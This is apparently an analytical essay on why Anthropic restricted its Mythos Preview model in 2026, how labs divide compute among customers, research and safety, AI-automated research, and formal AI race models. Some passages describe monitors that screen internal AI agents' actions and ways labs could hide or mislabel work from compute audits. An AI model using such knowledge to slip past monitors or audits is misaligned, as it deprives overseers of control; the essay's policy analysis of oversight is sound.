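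An Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The spokesperson was responding to a report about 70 organisations, and the claim is plausible for a group that size. If each used $2 million worth of the model, the average credit for the first partners, their total use would come to $140 million at list price. Even if that price only just covered the cost, serving them would take about 6% of what Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic could have had enough compute for these organisations and still far too little for a general release.

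### Copying and publicity

The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's complaint averaged about 670 exchanges each, few enough for many of them to pass as ordinary customers. Limiting a model to 50 known organisations makes this kind of copying much harder. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards also covered copying, so Anthropic was evidently worried about it.

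Protection from copying looks like a welcome side effect of the restriction rather than a reason for it. Anthropic had kept selling its earlier models while rivals were copying them, so fear of copying had not been enough to make it withdraw a model. Some of the launch partners, including Google and Microsoft, also develop their own models. And the restriction kept copiers away from a Mythos-class model for only nine weeks.

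The publicity explanation is harder to test, since a true warning can attract as much attention as an exaggerated one. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, argues that AI companies hardly ever use warnings as hype and, if anything, play down what they believe. Amodei said in June that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially, though he would have reason to say so whether or not it was true. A company seeking publicity would normally want to sell the product while attention was highest. Advertising a model that nobody could buy made more sense if Anthropic couldn't yet sell it anyway, because of danger or a lack of compute.

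### The June release as a test

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails", according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). If the safeguards were the only thing that had changed since April, the release would be strong evidence that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of the danger.

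But Anthropic also had more compute by then. It had started renting chips from SpaceX in May. Amodei said in the June interview that a lab with enough demand could get the compute it needed, though "it might just take a month or two", which is about how long the restriction had lasted.

The price had also fallen to twice that of Opus. The forum reader had not expected costs to fall that far until the end of the year. Anthropic may have accepted a smaller margin, or Fable 5 may have needed much less compute than Mythos Preview. If Fable 5 did need much less, Anthropic had met the condition it set in its leaked draft. Better safeguards, more machines and a cheaper model all arrived within nine weeks, so we cannot tell from the timing of the release which of them Anthropic had been waiting for.

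Anthropic did not wait for defenders to finish their repairs. In April, the security expert Alex Stamos described to Platformer an optimistic scenario in which software contains a huge but finite number of flaws that people could find and fix, but open-source maintainers were still far behind in late May. If Anthropic restricted the model because of danger, it must have thought its new safeguards were enough even with most of the reported flaws unrepaired.

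How Anthropic released the model is better evidence than the date. It blocked hacking requests on Fable 5 although this inconvenienced paying customers. Blocking them meant handing fewer than 5% of sessions to a smaller model, which saves little compute, so a shortage can't explain that choice. Anthropic was also still short of machines, and it managed the shortage by planning to charge subscribers extra after two weeks. Service improved over the summer, and Anthropic reported 99.36% uptime for claude.ai over the 90 days to 26 August, or about 14 hours of disruption. But service incidents did not drop until August, when they fell to 26 from 54 in July, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026).

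Anthropic was willing to sell a Mythos-class model while it was short of compute, as long as the model had safeguards. In April it could also have managed demand with prices and limits, but it didn't yet have safeguards it trusted. This is the best reason to think danger played a real part in the original decision to hold back Mythos Preview. The main reason for doubt is Mythos Preview's higher price. If that price reflected the cost of running the model, each customer would have taken two and a half times as much compute from other users as a Fable 5 customer for the same number of tokens.

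### What a cheap restriction reveals

Anthropic might have decided against a general release of Mythos Preview without safeguards in April even if it had had plenty of computing capacity, and it might have decided against one for lack of capacity even if the model had been harmless. If both are true, the decision had no single reason, and it is more useful to ask what Anthropic would have done with a dangerous model and enough capacity to sell it.

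The April decision is weak evidence of whether the lab would have withheld Mythos Preview if it had had spare compute, because withholding a model costs less when compute is short. In the earlier example, withholding cost a lab $50 million a month when it had no spare machines and $250 million when half its machines would stand idle without the release. If a lab withholds a model in the first case, we learn that it values the added safety at more than $50 million a month, but not whether it would give up $250 million.

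Withholding a model during a compute shortage is weak evidence that a lab is cautious. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we think a lab is equally likely to be cautious or mainly commercial. A cautious lab withholds a dangerous model 90% of the time, whatever its capacity. A commercial lab withholds it 80% of the time when compute is short but only 20% of the time when it has spare capacity. If we see a lab withhold a dangerous model during a shortage, the probability that it is cautious rises from 50% to only 53%, compared with 82% if the lab has spare capacity.

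A cautious lab would also have restricted Mythos Preview in April, so the decision isn't evidence that Anthropic's caution is a cover for commercial motives. Amodei's statement that the restriction hurt the company is some evidence of caution, but it would be stronger evidence if it included a figure.

### What Anthropic could disclose

The most useful disclosure would be Anthropic's conditions for a general release as they stood before 7 April. If the company had decided not to sell the model without better safeguards, however much compute it had, a dated record could show that. The record would be more convincing if it also showed whether Anthropic considered selling Mythos Preview only to customers who paid by the token, and why it decided against this. Rejecting the idea because of misuse would support the danger explanation, while rejecting it for lack of compute would mean Thompson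 was largely right.

Anthropic could also publish how much demand it forecast for Mythos Preview at different prices, how many chips it would have needed to meet that demand, and how many it could have made available in April. These figures would show whether a paid general release was feasible. Competitors would learn a lot from them, so an independent auditor might have to examine them privately and publish only the conclusion.

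Internal records could establish what Anthropic intended in April, but not how it would act if it had a stronger incentive to sell a model. To learn that, outsiders would need to see Anthropic withhold a model that it had enough computing capacity to serve. They could judge such a decision more easily if Anthropic published its safety conditions for each new model in advance and disclosed roughly how much spare capacity it had when it made the decision.

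## Where the compute goes when a model is not sold

A lab that doesn't sell a model needs few machines to serve it, so it can use the rest to serve older models, train the next one, support internal use or run safety tests. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview for their own work while most customers waited for it. Depending on how a lab divides its machines, restricting a model can speed up its research.

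### What happens to the machines

When compute is scarce, withholding a model may not change how machines are allocated. In April 2026, Opus customers and Anthropic's researchers kept the machines that a general release of Mythos Preview would have taken from them. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 can't show how much difference this made, because they combine the months before and after the decision.

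A large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips, so a lab can't use every machine that serves customers for one. The hardware requirements are looser for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts a task many times and the lab adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeeded. Producing the attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering customers, so machines spread over several sites can do it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes a way to audit how labs use their machines, classes these attempts as "internal inference", along with coding agents and evaluations.

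Withholding a model also leaves the lab with less training material. Dean and Larsen use a separate category for compute that both serves customers and contributes to training, for example because the lab trains on the conversations. A model with 50 customers produces far fewer conversations than one with millions, so the lab sees fewer of the unusual failures it would want to fix.

### Why holding a model back can speed up research

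Researchers need machines to find out which of their ideas work, and the machines are useless without ideas to test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

**Software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

In this formula, labour includes work by people and AI. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute. If it sells a new model, it uses 30 for customers and 70 for research. If it withholds the model, it uses 20 for customers and 80 for research. Research compute is then 14% higher, and by the formula progress is about 6% faster.

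Using the withheld model internally may speed up research more than the computing capacity freed by not selling it does. If the model makes the lab's research labour one and a half times as productive, progress is 25% faster. But a lab can sell a model and use it internally at the same time, so it would get most of this gain anyway. Withholding the model adds only the 6% gain from the freed capacity.

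Even that gain may not last. In an earlier example, a new model earned $2.50 per dollar of compute. Selling it on 10 units of compute would bring in enough to pay for 25 more, or almost 17 at a 50% premium for short-term rental, before other costs. A lab that wants as much research compute as possible should therefore sell the model and rent more machines, if any are available. Withholding a model speeds up research mainly when there are no machines to rent, which SemiAnalysis found was the case in early 2026. The speedup lasts only until the lost revenue limits how much compute the lab can order.

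### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that using AI in its own development can "compress development timelines". thezvi reads "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the company's core business plan, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this trend could lead, if labs have enough compute, to *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

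In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large pieces under close direction, and none was at AL5.

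To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did the tasks and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude may overrate or underrate its own contribution, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise without the records.

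The index doesn't directly measure the lab's pace of research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the lab would work 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

Many copies of Claude do this work at once. About 30,000 AI agents, which carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction, were running on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is nearly six per employee, based on Anthropic's headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September. An automatic monitor screens every action the agents take. In August it blocked more than 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, but only about 50 reach a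 person.

Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had published its own update on automating research earlier that month. In that update, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. Each lab measured its own systems in its own way, so these figures don't show which has automated more.

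### How much faster research has become

Anthropic's earlier evidence on how much AI speeds up research was weak. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could do all of it.

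Even a reliable productivity survey would be hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic reported that Mythos had made its employees about four times as productive, but estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and guesses that a roughly fivefold speedup of research labour would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would already have nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, which is a reason to doubt that the gain was so large.

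In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its own pace. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Opus 5.5, released that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR's next report, published on 5 November, gave a higher figure. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, again with great uncertainty.

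This newer evidence largely supersedes the September finding, though a true figure of 1.3 would be far from a doubling. METR noted that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Employees put little effort into their answers, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

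METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. Tadepalli thinks research compute, which runs the experiments, explains much of it. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the lab has a strong reason to give them more machines to test those ideas on. By his estimate, counting those machines reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. He concludes that this is a reason to favour rules that limit research compute. The machines a lab saves by not selling a model could also matter more to its progress than we would expect from METR's 80%.

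A faster lab could build a better model, which would make the lab faster still. Whether this continues depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose a lab took ten months to build its last model, and the new model makes its research labour 1.5 times as productive. With the same research compute, the lab works 1.25 times as fast. If the next model takes 20% more research, the lab finishes it in 9.6 months and the cycle speeds up. If it takes 40% more, the lab needs 11.2 months and the cycle slows down. If the lab also increases its research compute by 50%, it finishes the model that takes 40% more research in 9.3 months.

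In a July 2026 note for METR, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models this feedback to find out whether it could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. One lab doubling its pace over a year isn't enough to answer that question. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but its researchers had changed their minds about the obstacles several times and weren't confident in this conclusion.

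### How much compute goes to safety

A lab could also give safety researchers the compute it saves by withholding a model. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. In the earlier example, 6% of the 70 research units is 4.2 units, so adding the ten units saved would more than triple the compute for safety.

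The lab would also need people to use the freed compute well. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time while needing less compute than training a frontier model. By the end of November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from its training and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

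MIT Technology Review reported in September that OpenAI was shifting 5 to 10% of its compute to safety. This isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 6%, which was safety's share of research compute in a single week. OpenAI's figure describes an increase, so a lab that gave safety 2% of its compute and then shifted another 5% would be at 7%. Research took about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so 6% of research compute is only about 4% of the total. A single week's share may also not last. If Anthropic had started a large training run the next Monday, the safety share would have fallen even if safety researchers had lost no machines.

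The figures can change meaning as people repeat them. Ghaffary described Anthropic's numbers as 6 to 12% of its "computing resources" going to "safety monitoring", which is a share of a larger total, and for a narrower activity, than Anthropic's figures described.

Labs can also define "safety" broadly, because much of their work improves both safety and capability. Teaching a model to follow instructions more closely makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also makes it a better product. Anthropic says its figures are conservative because when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. Dean and Larsen propose a stricter rule: anything that makes models more capable counts as capability work, whatever else it does.

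Suppose a lab uses 3 of its 100 units of research compute for work that only improves safety, 3 for work that mainly improves safety but also makes its models more capable, 6 for work that does both equally, and 88 for work that only improves capability.

| What the lab counts as safety work | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Only work with no benefit to capability (Dean and Larsen's rule) | 3% |
| Also work that mainly improves safety (close to Anthropic's rule) | 6% |
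| Any work with a safety benefit | 12% |

The lab could therefore report four times as much safety work without moving a single machine.

Dean and Larsen want labs to log every job and an outside auditor to check how they classify it. Labs would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects they had labelled as non-capability work, picked at random in proportion to their compute. If a fifth of that compute were mislabelled, about six of the 30 descriptions would be of mislabelled projects, and outside experts might recognise some of them. A lab could still hide work on machines outside the audit. Dean and Larsen argue that further checks could keep the error to about 6% even if labs tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the entire share Anthropic uses for safety.

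### The 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at developing future models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The wait is a voluntary trial, and Amodei wants the law to require a much longer one. He said the delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and it gives researchers time to study the model first.

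A 14-day wait will hardly slow Anthropic down, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If each new model makes research 10% faster than the one before, the lab loses about 1.4 days of progress per model. The loss may be smaller if the lab would have spent some of those days testing anyway. The main benefit of waiting is therefore the time to study the model, and two weeks is short for finding a fault that shows up only in long or unusual tasks.

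The rule doesn't apply to models that fall short of the frontier. It also lets Anthropic use a new model for security and safety research during the wait, once the company has cleared the model for internal use. The research exemption is sensible because the strongest model may be the best at finding weaknesses in the lab's own defences. While Anthropic was putting off its next training run, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But the exemption has the same weakness as the safety shares, because a model that repairs the training software for security reasons may also improve the next training run.

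The 14 days begin when training ends, but labs also save versions of a model during training, and the published terms don't appear to cover those versions. Anthropic could close this gap by applying the rule to any version that outperforms its previous best model.

The main objection is that outsiders can't check whether Anthropic follows the rule. Customers can see when a model goes on sale, but not when its training ended or what it worked on the next day. An auditor would need records of which model ran each job, who started it and what it produced. Dean and Larsen suggest verifying this kind of wait with logs that would include the model, the user, the time and links to any research jobs that an agent launched. The auditor could search the logs from a new model's first 14 days for capability work, though someone would still have to judge what each job was for.

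Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. But thezvi says the labs are giving evaluators less than this implies, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can't see the records of computing jobs would have to rely on Anthropic's own account of how it uses its compute.

### The models outsiders don't see

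While a lab uses a model internally without selling it, everyone else judges the state of AI from a weaker one. METR's November report covered three unreleased Anthropic models, which it called Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Model 2 was therefore at least three months old when the public learned of it. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, progress that once took nearly six months takes three.

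As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at the released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its usual rate. The speed-up became clear only after METR included the unreleased models. A government that relied on public models would have had the same incomplete evidence when deciding how urgently to act.

The Straits Times reported that by the end of November Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. If Anthropic keeps using new models internally during such a pause, the gap between the models it uses and those it releases grows. It has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which limits that gap. A law could address the gap by requiring tests before internal use as well as before sale. Amodei has proposed requiring labs to assess a model's risks when they begin training it and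 again when they begin using it internally.

Outsiders would learn less from such assessments if labs could remove the important parts. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. That is a fair reason to keep the details from rivals, but a regulator bound to secrecy could still read them.

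## What formal models of races say about investment and caution

Outsiders know little about how a lab divides its compute, but they can work out what competing labs would do under stated assumptions. Spence and Dixit treated the product as harmless in their models of capacity. In a race model, each competitor also decides how careful to be, and a careless one can harm everyone.

### A race between two teams

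*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, m. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

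A team values building a safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team building a safe AI first at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an e of 1 finds losing as bad as a disaster.

The number m is the largest possible gap in capability between teams, so it determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which is enough for the weakest team to overtake the strongest if m is 0.5, but closes only half of the largest possible gap if m is 2.

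Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's. A lab can be in this position even if it knows its staff and budget, because it may not know how hard the problem is. Both teams choose the same safety level, s, so each wins half the time. One team then considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, x.

The cut changes the result only if the team was going to lose by less than x, which happens with probability of about x/m. Winning is then worth s, while letting the rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains the difference, se. The expected benefit is therefore x × se/m. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds x to the chance of disaster, which costs x/2. The team stops cutting when the benefit and the cost are equal:

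**s = m/(2e), or 1 if m/(2e) is larger than 1**

Armstrong and colleagues give the general formula for n teams as m/(en), which is the same when n is 2.

With e = 1 and m = 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.25, and the race ends in disaster 75% of the time. If m is 2 instead, each chooses s = 1 and there is no disaster. In the first case, both teams would be better off if both chose complete safety, because each would still win half the time and its expected payoff would rise from 0.125 to 0.5. But either team could then do better by reducing its safety level slightly, so they need some way to hold each other to complete safety.

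### Close rivals, more teams and more information

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up, whose capability is lower by g. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − g, so winning would be worth about s − g to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to undercut if s(1 − e) is at least s − g, which holds when s is at most g/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of g/e, or complete safety if g is larger than e.

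With e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, while a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. Leaders are less cautious in a close race because the runner-up could overtake them with a small cut to its own safety level.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2030. If capacity largely determines capability, build-outs of the same size would leave neither lab with a large enough lead to be careful. Each lab can have a good reason to match the other's orders, even though matching them makes the race closer and more dangerous.

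More teams and more information also raise the risk in most cases. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e = 1.

| Teams and spread of capability | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, m = 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, m = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, m = 0.5 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
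| Five teams, m = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety, whereas a team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has to choose a safety level that suits the average case. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. At m = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

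### When labs can buy more compute

The teams in this model cannot buy capability, although frontier labs spend most of their money on it. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each lab buys as much compute as it wants at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all labs. In the paper's main version of the model, any lab can cause a disaster, and then no lab gets the prize.

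They assume that performance and safety grow with compute as follows:

**Performance = B × (compute for performance)^β**

**Safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ**

A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. "Safety" here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a lab with a safety of 9 has odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of avoiding one.

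When the labs are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and a lab doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise from 9 to about 10.7 when θ is 0.5, but fall to about 6.4 when θ is 2. They fall in the second case because the extra safety work isn't enough to offset how much harder the extra performance makes the system to secure.

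Labs also divide their compute differently when its price changes. The next table shows the solutions to these equations when the price of compute halves for two identical labs. Each lab starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster and loses only the prize if one happens.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for safety | 1.8 times as much | 2.2 times as much |
| Safety's share of compute | Falls from 18% to 16% | Rises from 25% to 30% |
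| Money spent on safety | Falls by 8% | Rises by 11% |
| Chance that neither lab causes a disaster | Rises from 81% to 83% | Falls from 81% to 78% |

In both cases, labs spend more on safety as their systems become more dangerous, because each extra dollar of safety work prevents more harm. The extra spending isn't enough to cancel the added danger, so a lab that reports giving safety a growing share of its compute could be building riskier systems than before.

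Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know far less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does. They think θ could be low or even negative for products that people would buy only if they were safe, such as self-driving cars. I would guess that θ is higher for a model that can find security flaws, because the same skill makes it both useful and dangerous.

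The relevant cost in this model is that of a lab's next unit of compute, which is almost nothing if the lab has idle machines and high during a shortage. So if θ is high, the industry could become less safe when its large orders arrive and compute is no longer scarce, even if contract prices don't change.

Jensen and colleagues also find that if only one lab gets a discount on compute, a small discount can make a disaster more likely, while a very large one makes it much less likely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the prize has a fixed size, so the favoured lab gains nothing from more performance once it is sure to win. In practice, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to several labs and build their own models, so a small discount is much more likely than a very large one.

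The model leaves out researchers and data. It assumes that each lab chooses once, with full knowledge of the others, and cannot drop out. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them.

### A laggard that can still win

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wide gap is safe because the runner-up gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models rival states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits unless it catches up. But a laggard that is very hostile and not far behind will deploy despite the risk, and in that case catching up lowers the risk to both sides.

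In a made-up example with the same payoffs as before (1 for winning, 1 − e for losing and 0 for a disaster), a laggard that waits wins 10% of the time and loses 90%. If it deploys an unfinished system now, it wins 40% of the time, loses 40% and causes a disaster 20%. The expected payoff is 1 − 0.9e for waiting and 0.8 − 0.4e for deploying, so the laggard deploys if e is above 0.4.

Now suppose the laggard catches up and would win half the time by waiting. Waiting is then worth 1 − 0.5e, which is more than the gamble is worth, however much the laggard minds losing. A much weaker laggard also waits if its gamble would win only 5% of the time and lose 75%, because the risk of disaster isn't worth taking.

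People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game like this leaves out boards, lawyers and safety teams, so it is better evidence about the temptation to develop unsafely than about what a company would do.

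These results complicate the case for buying compute to stay safely ahead, because a modest lead may leave a rival desperate and still able to win. The small and large discounts in Jensen and colleagues' model support the same conclusion through a different mechanism. How far this applies to companies depends on e. A lab that only fears losing sales should have a fairly low e, while a lab that thinks its rivals would be reckless with powerful AI might have a high e and so might take more risk itself.

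### Customers, research and safety in one model

Labs also need compute to serve customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each divide their compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period in which AI progresses from automating software engineering for AI to surpassing human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that reaches the end of that period early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

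Consider a lab deciding whether to take one more month. It loses a month's discounting, r, and some of its chance of winning the prize. It also lowers the danger, but with N labs it counts only 1/N of the industry's danger as coming from its own work. It therefore accepts the delay only if the month reduces danger by at least:

**Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule bound all the labs, none would lose ground to another and the rule would take account of the whole danger, so the threshold would be just r, or 0.25%. (The percentages refer to cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period.)

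| What the labs do | Research share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows as far as the common rule would require | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All race, with safety's share raised from 5% to 25% | 75% | 54% |
| A common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

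One lab's restraint achieves about 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it applied to all three labs. Its rivals slow down somewhat, because they have less to fear from it, but they don't stop. Requiring more safety work helps too, though the labs undo part of the gain by racing faster. Stafford and his co-authors found a similar effect, in which making a risky technology safer encourages rivals to use it.

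I put much more weight on the direction of these results than on their size. Gan took the 75% danger at full speed and the 18-month race length from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs give half their compute to research and chose κ to produce that share, so the model can't be used to test whether they would. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead, an unlimited common rule lowers it to about 4%.

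In Gan's model, labs also earn nothing from customers, and compute doubles every six months whatever they do. Because of this growth, halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months. In reality, a lab's sales affect how much compute it can order next.

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published all its capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and in the model they all slow to the pace of the common rule. This result need not conflict with McCandlish's argument that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up would increase the danger, because it requires every lab to publish. If one lab publishes and the others keep their own work secret, they can use its findings to go faster and still hope to win.

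### If there is no single winner

OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and many companies use models from both. If second place is worth three-quarters as much as first, e is 0.25. In the two-team case with m = 0.5, safety then rises from 0.25 to 1. The low safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model therefore comes largely from the assumption that the loser gets little or nothing.

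Speed is an advantage even in a race with no finish. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams divide the market each round according to how fast they develop, so a careful team loses some income every round. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that companies in a perpetual race have reason to hurry while they are close together.

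*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such a race between two firms. Each firm continuously earns profits that rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Knowledge about safety improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and by 10% if they advanced only as fast as safety did. Racing together adds 10 points of growth, so both firms would do better at the slower pace if racing carried a disaster risk of more than 10% a year. Each might still be tempted to race alone, since it would gain at the other's expense. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either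 outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Development costs nothing in this model, which is unrealistic for a lab choosing how much compute to order but fairly accurate for one that has already signed take-or-pay contracts. Firms in the model also can't pay for faster progress on safety, so the model can't show whether they would spend their earnings on making AI safer.

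In a repeated race, a firm that can hide a new capability for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that a single race is safest when competitors lack information about capabilities. Jensen and colleagues cite later work in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. I think the repeated race better describes labs that release new models every few months. If so, the months during which Anthropic used its unreleased models in private made mutual restraint harder.

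A lab that expects AI to start building its own successors may act as if only one lab could win, even while the market supports several companies.

### Accidents before the finish, and who pays for them

In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can cause harm, and only at the end of the race. But in April 2026, with the race still going on, Mythos Preview could already take over a small, weakly defended network. The paper therefore leaves out a benefit of restricting a release, which can prevent harm now even if it does nothing to slow the race. It also leaves out the danger from labs that will never win.

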